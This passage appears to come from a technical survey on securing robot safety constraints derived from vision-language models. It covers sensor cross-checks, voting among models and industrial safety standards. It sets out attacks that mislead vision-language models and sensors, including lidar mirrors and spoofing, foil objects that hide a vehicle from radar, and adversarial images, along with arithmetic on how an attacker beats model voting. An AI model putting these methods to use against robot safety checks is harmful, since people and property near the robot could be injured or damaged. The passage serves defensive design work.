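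Neither feature would stop an attack that redirects the lidar's own light. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirror-like surfaces to add objects to a lidar's view or remove them. A pulse that hits a tilted mirror reflects onto another surface and returns by the same route. The lidar calculates the point's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it records a point behind the mirror and none on the mirror itself.

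Yahia and colleagues checked their model of these reflections in physical experiments and studied the effects on Autoware. The mirrors disrupted object detection and caused errors in its occupancy grid, a map of free and blocked space. This is a more serious problem for a safety check than Cao and colleagues' cone, because an occupancy grid doesn't depend on recognising objects. A robot that ignored the detector and relied only on measured distances could still be misled by a mirror.

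False lidar points can also make a robot misjudge its own position. Many robots build a map and locate themselves in it by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds false points in changing patterns chosen to disrupt this matching. It worked in cities and indoors, where earlier attacks had often failed because there were many real features to match. If a robot stored the forbidden space above a laptop at a fixed place in its map, an error in its estimate of its own position would make it apply the safety constraint in the wrong place relative to the real laptop.

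Their defence estimates the robot's movement from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without using light. A sudden disagreement between this estimate and the lidar reveals the attack, and the robot can then limit the error in its position. The defence does not check what the objects around the robot are.

### One object against camera, lidar and radar

Adding radar makes the attacker's task harder, but one object can still affect all three sensors. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) used cardboard covered with metal foil and a coloured pattern. The pattern misleads the camera detector. The cardboard blocks some of the lidar points on a real vehicle and adds others. When tilted at the right angle, the foil reflects radar waves away from the radar.

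The foil can work even if it covers only part of the vehicle. A radar reports an object only when its echo exceeds a threshold set above the background noise, so the attacker only has to weaken the echo below that threshold. Lowering the threshold would make the attack harder but cause more false alarms from trees and lamp posts.

In tests with a real self-driving vehicle, two small objects of this kind continuously hid a vehicle from the combined system. Drones could carry them into place and leave after a few seconds. The materials are cheap, but Zhu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the whole detection system and had data from the same models of sensor. The attacker also chose the road, the weather and the vehicle to hide, and calculated the objects' positions and angles beforehand.

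An attacker could instead use a separate device for each sensor. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) proposes projecting infrared light into a camera while a laser adds matching points to the lidar data, so that both sensors detect the same nonexistent object. This attack is untested, and according to the review, there has been little research on attacks that target the step that combines camera and lidar data.

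### Disturbing camera and radar separately

How much radar helps when a camera fails depends on how the software uses it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five networks that combine camera and radar data, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances across the image. They disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded data, using eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance.

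The table compares the strongest vertical motion blur with radar distance errors of 200%. The percentages are calculated from the published scores:

| Network | Measure | Camera blurred | Radar distances wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection accuracy | −25% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection accuracy | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Average distance error | +116% to +175% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | Average distance error | +412% | +13% |
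| DORN | Average distance error | +333% | +17% |

RC-PDA has a range because the paper gives two sets of blur results for it. Zhou and colleagues also say that even the weakest vertical blur raised distance errors by 251%, but that figure applies only to Cam&mmWave. The increase was 104% for DORN and at most 48% for RC-PDA.

Camera disturbances did more damage in every network, although a blurred image and a wrong radar distance can't be compared on a common scale. The experiments show which sensor the networks depend on, but they don't show how much damage a determined attacker could do, because none of the disturbances was optimised against a particular network.

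Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the order of processing. Detectors of this kind commonly look for possible objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match them. False radar points therefore have little effect, but radar also can't add an object that the camera missed.

AEGIS, the robot safety system that relies on a vision-language model to name one obstacle, has the same weakness. It uses depth data to shape the barrier around that obstacle but not to add barriers around others, so an accurate distance sensor can improve the existing safety constraint but can't supply a missing one. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability, checking the sensors against each other and switching to a fallback when one fails badly, but they did not test these measures.

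### Compared with printing a sign

A printed note needs paper and a place where the camera can see it. Samarakoon and colleagues' notes misled several models without being designed for any of them. The attacks on combined sensors need more preparation:

| Attack | Equipment | Placement | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered cone (Cao and colleagues) | 3D printer, industrial-grade for a one-metre cone | In the vehicle's lane | Both detectors, and recordings of the road |
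| Camera patch (Cheng and colleagues) | Printer, and about 15 hours on one workstation graphics card | On the road close ahead, or on the object to hide | The combined network, and recordings of the scene |
| False lidar points (Hallyburton and colleagues) | Light sensor, laser, lens and timing electronics | In line with a real object, with a clear view of the lidar | Rough position of the object |
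| Foil-covered cardboard (Zhu and colleagues) | Cardboard, foil, printed pattern and a carrier such as drones | Calculated positions and angles near the vehicle to hide | The full detection system, and data from similar sensors |

The camera patch is the attack most like a sign, since both are printed and neither needs special hardware at the scene. Most of the effort goes into obtaining the network's parameters and suitable recordings. Spoofing requires little information, but the attacker must aim a laser at the lidar.

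A sign adds almost nothing to a point cloud, so lidar should still detect the object behind it. But if the sign makes a vision-language model call a laptop a book, the attacker doesn't need to hide anything from the lidar, because an accurate measurement of a flat object on a desk is consistent with either label.

### From roads to rooms

Nearly all of this evidence comes from road vehicles, so the success rates above can't be applied directly to a robot in a kitchen. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 500 papers on the safety of robots and other physical AI systems, and named the fragility of combined sensors as a problem that research has overlooked.

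The robot has some advantages over a car. It moves slowly, so it can stop and look again from another angle. Cao and colleagues optimised their cone for a car that stayed within 10 centimetres of the centre of its lane as it approached, whereas an arm with a camera on its wrist sees a desk from many directions. An attacker also couldn't hide a laptop by reshaping it, as Cao and colleagues did with the cone, and would have to cover it or put something beside it.

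The sensors differ too. Guesmi and Shafique list a minimum range of one metre for the VLP-16, which is too long for measuring objects near a gripper. They also list the Intel L515, which works from 25 centimetres to 9 metres. Other robots, including the one used by Brunke and colleagues, have depth cameras, some of which measure distance by comparing two images or projecting a pattern. Spoofing equipment made for a rotating car lidar may not affect these cameras, but they may have other weaknesses.

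Other differences favour the attacker. Homes already contain mirrors, windows and shiny appliances, so an extra reflective surface would attract less attention than one on a road. A patch of 2 by 2.5 metres is conspicuous on asphalt but could pass for a rug in a home. A laser could stay in one place with a steady view of the robot, so the attacker would not have to aim it from a moving vehicle.

The detectors may also be weaker indoors. A driving system has to recognise a limited set of objects, many of them large and well separated. On a crowded desk, a closed laptop may rise only a couple of centimetres above the surface, so lidar may produce few points that distinguish it from a folder. An attacker might then need to mislead only the camera.

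## Checking a model's description against measured shape and distance

Lidar adds little protection against a misleading image if a network merges the camera and lidar data before anything compares them. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the cameras of two simulated driving systems that also use lidar, and the driving score fell by up to 99%. A cross-check keeps the two kinds of data separate. The vision-language model describes the scene from camera images, a lidar or depth camera measures shapes and distances, and ordinary software compares the results.

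### The steps of a cross-check

For a robot at a desk, the check could work like this:

1. The vision-language model names the objects and gives a box around each one in the camera image.
2. The range sensor produces a point cloud. Software removes the points of the desk surface and groups the rest into clusters, without naming them.
3. The software projects each cluster into the camera image, draws a box around it and measures its overlap with each of the model's boxes.
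4. It pairs the boxes that overlap most, then looks for clusters without a name and names without a cluster.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

A cluster without a name suggests that the model missed something. The robot should immediately put a collision barrier around the cluster and apply the strictest rule that fits the robot's load, such as carrying no liquid above the cluster. It can then query the model again about that part of the image. AEGIS guards against only one named obstacle, so it could do none of this.

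If the model names an object but the lidar has no matching cluster of points, the object may be false, but it may also be a glass vase or a sheet of paper too thin to measure. The robot should keep the constraint, slow down and look from another angle. If missing lidar points were enough to cancel a constraint, an attacker could use the check to remove real constraints, much as false points made CARLO reject real cars. If the model and the lidar still disagree after a second look, the robot can put the cup down in a clear place and ask a person.

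### Comparing how objects are arranged

Matching boxes is a weak test by itself. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, calculated how far an attacker could move objects in a car's lidar data without disturbing the match. The attacker maximises

Σⱼ ‖p′ⱼ − pⱼ‖, subject to overlap(camera box, projected lidar box j) ≥ ζ,

where pⱼ is the true position of lidar box j, p′ⱼ is the false one and ζ is the smallest overlap that the software accepts. Limits on the size of each box keep it plausible. Some boxes moved more than 40 metres with an overlap above 0.9. This is a calculated version of the frustum attack, which Hallyburton had earlier tested with a laser.

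Hallyburton and Pajic check camera data against lidar data by comparing the relations between objects. They turn each sensor's data into a scene graph, a list of statements such as "van, in front of, truck". For the camera, they prompt a large pretrained model to build the graph from the image. For the lidar, an ordinary detector finds three-dimensional boxes, and hand-written rules convert their positions into relations such as "left of", "in front of" and "near". Software then matches the objects in the two graphs and looks for relations that differ.

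Their main example comes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The scene contains a nearby car, a van and a bicycle at middle distance, and a truck far away. The two graphs matched until the researchers moved the van's lidar box farther away. The graphs then differed on the relation between the van and the truck. In two more examples, from real road recordings, the researchers moved a pedestrian and another van, and the graphs again differed.

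The only evidence is these three worked examples. Hallyburton and Pajic call the work a feasibility study and give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They edited the detected boxes directly instead of attacking a sensor, and the camera data was always correct. They also warn that noisy or incomplete graphs can lead to wrong conclusions, and that the large model is too slow for a moving car. The method also misses a false position that leaves the van in front of the truck and within the same "near" or "far" category, because no relation changes. And if an attacker adds the same false object to both sensors' data, as *SoK* proposed and *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) also describes, the graphs can match even though the object doesn't exist.

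When a robot's vision-language model is misled, the camera data is wrong and the lidar is right. The comparison works in this case too, so it could reveal an object that the model left out or put in the wrong place. A wrong name is harder to catch. If the model labels the laptop "book", its graph contains "book, right of, lamp" and the lidar's graph contains a flat object to the right of a tall one, so the two graphs don't conflict.

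### Which safety constraints geometry can confirm

Brunke and colleagues' robot already handles an object's shape separately from its label to some extent. The depth camera provides each object's points, and the robot builds the collision barrier from those points whatever the label. If CLIP labels the laptop "book", the robot no longer treats the column of space above it as forbidden, but the arm still won't hit the laptop.

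An open laptop is slightly easier to check by shape. Brunke and colleagues fit separate shapes to the keyboard and the screen, so the software could detect that an object labelled "book" has an upright panel at one end. But an open hardback or a picture frame could look similar, and a closed laptop is only a thin slab.

The same division applies to other constraints:

| Safety constraint | Can geometry confirm it? | What remains unconfirmed |
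|---|---|---|
| Do not hit the box | Yes: presence, distance and height | Nothing |
| Do not go beneath the table | Yes: a raised surface with space under it | Almost nothing |
| Slow down near a person | Partly: distance, size and often a human outline | Whether the shape is a person |
| Do not carry water above the laptop | Partly: where the rule would apply | Whether the object is a laptop and the cup holds water |
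| Keep the cup upright | Partly: the cup's tilt | Whether there is anything to spill |
| Do not touch the hot hair straightener | No | Temperature |
| Grip the vase gently | No | Fragility |
| Do not move someone else's papers | No | Ownership |

A designer can sometimes replace a constraint that depends on an object's name with a stricter one that doesn't. For example, the robot could carry an open cup only above bare desk, whatever objects are nearby. Lidar or a depth camera could then supply all the information the rule requires, except that the cup is full. The robot would have to take a longer route, and on a crowded desk there may be no route at all.

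### Heat, contents and weight

Other sensors can measure some of what geometry can't. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Night VLA*, showed the difference with a robot arm that had to pick up a hot or cold water bottle on command. The bottles looked identical and held water at about 60°C and 20°C. The researchers trained a separate version of the robot's model for each combination of sensors. They also had it dig up a warm chicken wing hidden under half a centimetre of cat litter, and choose between a real box and its reflection in a mirror. These are the results in normal light, without a safety filter:

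| Sensors | Correct bottle picked up (50 trials) | Buried object found (50 trials) | Reflection rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 32% | 14% | 2 of 20 |
| Colour and depth | 24% | 24% | 3 of 20 |
| Colour and thermal | 78% | 60% | 12 of 20 |
| All three | 72% | 74% | 4 of 20 |

Depth did not help with the bottles, which had the same shape. A thermal camera helped with the mirror because ordinary glass blocks the infrared light that warm objects emit, so the mirror appears as a surface near room temperature. Adding depth to the thermal version lowered its mirror score from 12 to 4. Yu and colleagues don't explain this, but the depth camera may have measured the reflection as if it were a second box. The mirror test scored only the first movement the model proposed, so it is weak evidence of how a complete robot would behave.

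Thermal cameras have also helped robots act on hazards. *ThermoAct* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared an arm that had two colour cameras with one that had a thermal camera in place of the outer colour camera. The arm with the thermal camera turned off a hot hair straightener in nine of ten trials and picked an overheated battery off a conveyor belt in eight of ten. The arm with only colour cameras succeeded in three of ten trials on each task. With so few trials the exact rates are uncertain, but both differences are large.

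In both systems, software turns temperatures into colours, and the resulting thermal image goes into the same model as the colour image. *Thermo-VLA* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot, goes further and adds thermal features to the numbers computed from the colour image. This may help the robot perform tasks, but an altered colour image could corrupt the combined result, as happened when networks merged camera and lidar data. A safety check should read the temperature separately, and a few lines of ordinary code can forbid contact with anything above 50°C.

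The software must also keep the full temperature range. Son and colleagues scaled their images to 20–35°C, so a warm cup and a straightener hot enough to burn might look equally bright. A thermal camera can't find an object that is the same temperature as its surroundings.

The robots in *OmniVLA* (2025) and *MuseVLA* (2026) used radar to find which closed box had an object inside, and microphones to locate a ringing phone under a cloth. The boxes in *OmniVLA* were cardboard or foam, because metal would block the radar signal. The radar shows that a box isn't empty, but that wouldn't help a robot tell whether a bottle holds bleach or juice.

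Weight is a simpler test for the cup. A quarter of a litre of water adds about 250 grams, which a force sensor in the robot's wrist could measure as soon as the arm lifts the cup. If the model has called the cup empty, the extra weight gives the robot a reason to keep it upright and away from the laptop. Touch can also confirm temperature. Son and colleagues cite a gripper that estimates an object's temperature with an infrared camera and then measures it by contact. A radio tag could identify the laptop and its owner, but only if somebody has attached one, and an attacker could remove it or copy it onto something else.

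Son et al. and Yu et al. measured whether the robots completed their tasks. Neither group attacked the colour images and then used another sensor to restore a missing constraint. The experiments therefore show that these sensors can supply the missing information, but not how well a safety check based on them would work.

### False alarms, glass and dark surfaces

Even a small error rate can make a cross-check unusable. If the software wrongly flags 1% of objects in each check, and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 14% of checks on a desk with 15 objects (1 − 0.99¹⁵). A robot that checked every second and stopped at each alarm would stop about eight times a minute. The robot should instead add a temporary constraint around the flagged object, and stop only if its planned path crosses the constrained area or the mismatch persists.

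Real errors won't be independent, because some materials cause them every time. Laser light can pass through clear glass, and a polished surface can reflect it away from the sensor. A drinking glass may therefore appear in the model's description but have no cluster in the lidar data. Very dark surfaces return little light, and Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* specifies detection only for objects that reflect at least 1.8% of it. Measuring again from the same place won't settle these cases. The robot needs another viewpoint or sensor, and it should keep the model's constraint until it has one.

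Timing can also create disagreements. Li and colleagues describe an attack that delayed lidar data by one frame and reduced a driving system's accuracy in locating objects by 88.5%. A slow arm at a desk has more time, but its software should still compare only measurements taken at nearly the same moment and treat late data as missing.

### Checking two camera tasks against each other

Some robots have no lidar, and a cheaper check compares two programs that use the same camera image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared object detection, which draws a labelled box around each object, with instance segmentation, which marks each object's exact outline. An object counts as consistent if both programs give it the same label and their regions overlap enough, for example by 50%. The consistency score simplifies to

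C = 2M/(D + S),

where M is the number of consistent objects, and D and S are the numbers of objects that the detection and segmentation programs found. A low score triggers an alarm.

The researchers attacked 1,000 road photographs with full access to one program at a time, changing pixels by up to 16 brightness steps. All 30 pairs of programs they tested exceeded 85% AUC, the chance that a random attacked picture scores lower than a random clean one, and the best pairs reached 99.9%. AUC covers every alarm threshold, so it doesn't give the share of attacks that a robot would catch at a particular setting.

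The best pairs were closely related programs. An attack on one usually damaged the other too, but the two then reported different false objects in different places, and the score fell close to zero. When the programs were less similar, the second often stayed fairly accurate, so the outputs differed less.

Chen and colleagues also designed an attack that rewards agreement between the two programs. For one pair, the average score was 0.91 on clean pictures, 0.34 when the attack only targeted both programs, and 0.52 when it also rewarded agreement. The defence still worked well, with an AUC of 95% when nearly all the weight was on agreement, although the researchers note that a better attack may be possible.

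These attacks ruined almost every detection in the picture. Hiding one laptop would be much less noticeable. If both programs would normally find the same ten objects and the attack hides the laptop from one program, the score is 2 × 9/(9 + 10), about 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean pictures. If it hides the laptop from both, the score is a perfect 1. A robot should therefore check each object near its path separately instead of relying on one score for the whole image.

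Sahu and colleagues' detector compares images from three overlapping cameras and across two successive frames, which helps when interference distorts the images differently. But a printed sign stays in place between frames and looks much the same to every camera. RoboSpoof's altered images would probably pass both checks too.

### Stopping near people without naming them

Factories have long used safety laser scanners, which don't need to recognize an object to protect people from a machine. A scanner sweeps an infrared beam across one plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. According to SICK's *Safety laser scanner*, it signals as soon as any object enters a protective field set by the installer. IDEC's *What is a safety laser scanner?* adds that installers can set up an outer warning zone, and that the machine can't restart while a person remains in the inner zone. A person,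 a chair and a cardboard box all trigger the scanner, so a misleading label can't switch the protection off.

The field must be large enough for the machine to stop before a person reaches it. Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* gives the required distance as

S = K × T + C + A.

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the scanner's response time plus the machine's stopping time. C and A are extra margins for things like a person's reach and measurement error. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, with a scanner that responds in 60 milliseconds and a robot that stops in 300 milliseconds, K × T is 58 centimetres. Keyence's scanner can wait for 16 scans instead of two before it signals, which should reduce false stops from dust but increases its response time to 480 milliseconds and K × T to 1.25 metres.

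The scanner also has limits. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these devices (IEC, 2025) covers detecting people and parts of people by diffuse reflection, in which rough surfaces scatter light in all directions. Glass and mirrors don't scatter light well, unlike skin and clothing. A scanner at ankle height won't detect a hand reaching across the desk. Since the scanner is a kind of lidar, some of the attacks on lidar might work on it.

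ISO 10218 is the current standard for industrial robots. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the robot itself, including protective stops and limits on speed and motion. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the complete installation. Both include two methods for working near people. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so it can't reach a person while moving. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. The new editions also add cybersecurity requirements, which matter here because an attacker who can change the robot's safety settings doesn't need to mislead a camera.

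If every vision-language model is wrong, the following protections can still work:

| Protection | What it depends on | Dangers it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | Anything solid in the scanned plane | Hands and people outside that plane |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Measured distance and the robot's stopping time | Harm to objects |
| Power and force limiting | Limits on the robot's own force | A knife, hot pan or corrosive liquid in the gripper |
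| Collision barriers built from measured shapes | Lidar or depth data | Spills and any other harm without a collision |

All four could work perfectly while the robot pours the cup of water over the laptop's keyboard. They also would not stop a robot from mixing bleach with ammonia, because that requires neither a person nearby nor a collision. ISO 10218 does not directly address these cases. Part 2 excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids and bases.

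## What an attacker must do under different rules for combining sources

Distance sensors and force limits can't keep a cup of water away from a laptop, so that constraint has to come from a source that can identify the objects. A designer who doesn't trust a single vision-language model can use several, but the robot then needs a rule for combining their outputs when they disagree. It can accept a safety constraint if any source reports it, if most do, or only if all do.

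Suppose the robot has n sources, each of which would report a needed constraint in an unaltered scene, and accepts a constraint once k of them report it. To remove the constraint, an attacker must mislead n − k + 1 sources, so that fewer than k reports remain. To add a false constraint, the attacker must make k sources report it. With five sources, the numbers are:

| Rule | Sources to mislead to remove a needed constraint | Sources to mislead to add a false one |
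|---|---|---|
| Any source reports it (k = 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Most sources report it (k = 3) | 3 | 3 |
| All sources report it (k = 5) | 1 | 5 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a change of rule makes one attack harder and the other easier.

Removing a constraint can be easier than you would expect from the number of sources an attacker must fool, because the sources don't have to make the same mistake. If one model calls the laptop a book, another calls it a tray and a third leaves it out, the constraint is still removed. To add a false constraint under the majority rule, the attacker needs several sources to make the same false report.

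A source should also vote only on constraints it can report, so a lidar should vote only on those that geometry can confirm. If two vision-language models and a lidar decide by majority, a constraint needs two votes. The lidar can't tell a laptop from any other flat object, so it never reports the rule about liquids, and both models must report it. The attacker then has to mislead only one model, as if the designer had required both to agree.

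### The model that is hardest to mislead

The published rates for M-Attack-V2 show how much the rule matters. In the first version of their study, Zhao and colleagues report success in 100% of attempts on GPT-5, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Claude 4. If all three models received the same 100 pictures, these rates nearly fix the result under each rule:

- **Any source.** The robot loses the constraint only when all three models fail. GPT-5 always fails, so the other two decide the result. Gemini was right about 3 pictures, and at most 3 of Claude's 30 failures can be on those. All three models therefore fail on at least 27 pictures and at most 30.
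- **Most sources.** The robot loses the constraint when two models fail. GPT-5 always fails, so one more failure is enough, and Gemini alone supplies 97. The majority fails on at least 97 pictures.
- **All sources.** GPT-5's failure removes the constraint every time.

This is an approximation because it treats every successful attack as a lost constraint, but the attacks replaced the subject of the whole picture instead of hiding one object.

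Accepting any report brings the failure rate down to about 30%, but Claude alone would have achieved that. The other two models improve on it by three percentage points at most. Their value is mainly insurance, since the designer may not know which model will be the most resistant next year. Among the newer models that Zhao and colleagues tested, it was a GPT model instead of Claude. The same arithmetic gives these ranges:

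| Attack and models | All three fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 | 27–30% | 97–100% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52–60% | 92–100% |
| The same newer models, with two more surrogates in the attack | 71–73% | 98–100% |

In the last row, the extra surrogates raised the success rate on GPT-6 Astra, and the joint rate rose with it. A better attack on the most resistant model therefore removes most of the protection, even if it works no better against the other models.

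An attacker can also try more than once. If 27% of pictures mislead all three models, an attacker who can query those models beforehand needs to test about four pictures on average to find one that works. Ten pictures would be enough 96% of the time, assuming that each has the same independent chance of working. The extra models then add a few minutes of computing to the attack and some queries that a provider might notice. An attacker who can't test pictures beforehand has to accept a 27% chance of success or risk discovery by trying several on the robot.

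### Where correlation matters

The ranges above are narrow because most of the individual rates are close to 100%. With weaker attacks, the result depends much more on whether the models fail on the same pictures. At half the perturbation budget, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on Grok 4.7 in 98% of attempts, on Gemini 3.8 Flash in 69% and on GPT-6 Astra in 44%. Given those rates, all three could have failed together on anywhere from 11% to 44% of the pictures.

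For two sources that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two sources each fail 30% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 9% of cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, both fail in 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or about 22%, of cases. The second source then removes little more than a quarter of the failures, instead of 70%. With three or more sources, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together, so a tester has to count the joint failures directly.

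This count is most needed for closely related models. On a larger set of 1,000 pictures, M-Attack-V2 misled GPT-6 Astra in 53% of attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol in 52% and GPT-6 Luna in 61%. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on about 17% of the pictures. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, all three would fail on 52%, and a robot that used all three would be no safer than one that used Sol alone.

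An attack can succeed about equally often against two models without fooling both on the same inputs. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested an attack called SimVLA, which alters pictures and their captions, on models that had to judge whether the two matched. It succeeded on 68.8% of pairs with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 70.6% with the 7-billion-parameter version. Given these rates, the attack could have fooled both versions on anywhere between 39% and 69% of pairs. It succeeded on 94.1% of pairs with LLaVA-Mistral, a model from another family. Requiring the attack to fool both LLaVA-Mistral and the larger Qwen model could therefore lower its success rate from 70.6% to no less than 65%.

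### The price of accepting any report

The any-source rule is the hardest one for an attacker who wants to remove a constraint, but it also accepts every source's mistakes. If five sources each report a false constraint in 5% of cases, and do so independently, the robot gets at least one in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23% of cases. The table adds the chance of losing a needed constraint during an attack that misleads each source 30% of the time, again independently:

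| Rule for five sources | Needed constraint missing | False constraint accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any source reports it | 0.2% | 23% |
| Most sources report it | 16% | 0.1% |
| All sources report it | 83% | Almost never |

If the five sources always failed together, every row would read 30% and 5%, and the choice of rule would make no difference.

Under the any-source rule, an attacker who wants to stop the robot can target whichever source is easiest to mislead. For example, a robot using this rule would have accepted every false alarm that Shi and colleagues' photographs caused in one guard model, even though the other guard models raised almost none of them.

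Plant engineers face the same choice, since shutting down a refinery for no reason is also expensive. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook 2010 Edition* (2009), a guide for the oil and gas industry, calculates lost production alongside the chance that the safety system won't work. Engineers can also choose a different rule for each part of the system. In an example from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a system that protects equipment from high pressure has three pressure sensors and acts when two of them agree, so one faulty sensor can't cause or prevent a shutdown. The system also has two shut-off valves, and closing either one is enough.

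A robot could vary its response in a similar way. It could slow down and go around an object reported by one source, but stop only if two sources reported it. A single false report would then delay the task without ending it. This compromise fails when there is no way around the object, because the robot must then either stop based on one report or ignore the report.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

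Software engineers tested voting among independent sources long before vision-language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the computer takes the majority answer. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

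Each of the 27 programs was right on more than 99% of a million random tests. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, but only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared failures occurred because more than one programmer made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times as a result and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programs from different universities also failed together, so separating the teams did not eliminate shared failures.

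Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small program and concluded only that voting may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these 48 failed together, compared with about 115 inputs if failures were independent. Changing the AI system or the programming language did not remove the shared failures. The most common fault was using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains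 them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of all single-program failures came from one bad program, which two good ones can easily outvote. Almost a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on the same inputs. Voting therefore worked well against errors unique to one program but poorly against shared errors, which are the kind an attacker would look for to defeat a vote.

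A second study suggests that combining different models helps more than repeated attempts by the same one, though the different models' failures are still far from independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs from different models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. These results concern ordinary errors in code, not attacks.

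Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't prove failures are independent when the required failure rate is very low. Even if none of 100 altered pictures misled all of a robot's models at once, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, and the result would apply only to the attack that made those pictures.

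Some systems treat any disagreement as a fault instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that were controlled by two separately written programs and turned red whenever the programs' results differed. This works because a red signal is nearly always safe. A robot holding a full cup has no such simple, safe default. The rule also can't catch an error when both programs make the same one.

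### Common-cause factors

Safety engineers have a standard way to allow for shared failures in equipment. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines a common cause failure as one in which one or more events make two or more separate channels fail at the same time and the system fails as a result, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The usual model divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. For two components that each fail with probability p,

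P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

When p is small, the first term dominates, and β has nearly the same effect as the correlation ρ in the earlier formula.

Engineers long based β on expert judgement and figures from nuclear plants. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They recommended values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. For gas detectors, the value rose from 7% to 15%. If each of two detectors fails 1% of the time, that change raises the estimated chance that both fail from 0.08% to 0.16%. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 0.01%.

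These values don't directly apply to a robot's models. The method in IEC 61508-6, the guide to applying the standard, covers hardware-related failures, and Hauge and colleagues counted causes such as corrosion, unsuitable components and poor maintenance. By contrast, an attacker deliberately chooses the shared cause. In the M-Attack-V2 example, at least 27 of Claude's 30 failures (90%) coincided with failures of both other models.

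Hauge and colleagues also developed checklists, which may be more useful to a robot's designer than the numbers. For each type of equipment, they list possible shared causes of failure and the defences against them. A list for a robot would include sources that use the same camera, use the same image encoder or can all read signs. The designer could then choose each new source because it lacks one of these weaknesses, rather than relying on a different brand.

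### What each added source costs the attacker

Security evaluators already have scales for rating the difficulty of an attack. GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards group for secure devices, describes one that gives points for the time the attack takes, the expertise it needs, knowledge of the target and the window of opportunity. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also counts access to sample devices and special equipment in its *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025).

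These scales were made for smartcards and similar hardware, so the comparison for a robot has to be rougher. It assumes the any-source rule and an attacker who already has a picture or note that misleads the robot's first model:

| Added source | Extra work if the attacker knows the source | Extra work if the attacker doesn't | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model, with the same image encoder | Often none | Often none | One more query |
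| Differently trained model | Optimise one image against both, if the new model's parameters are public | More surrogates and more attempts, but a printed note may work unchanged | One more query, and a wait for the slower model |
| Source that does not read | A second change to the scene besides the note | A note alone will probably fail, though an altered image may still work | A separate detector, or software that covers text and a second query |
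| Range sensor | A changed shape, a mirror or a laser, but nothing extra for the laptop rule | Much the same | Extra hardware and calibration, but little delay |

An attacker who can edit the camera feed avoids this work for every source except the range sensor.

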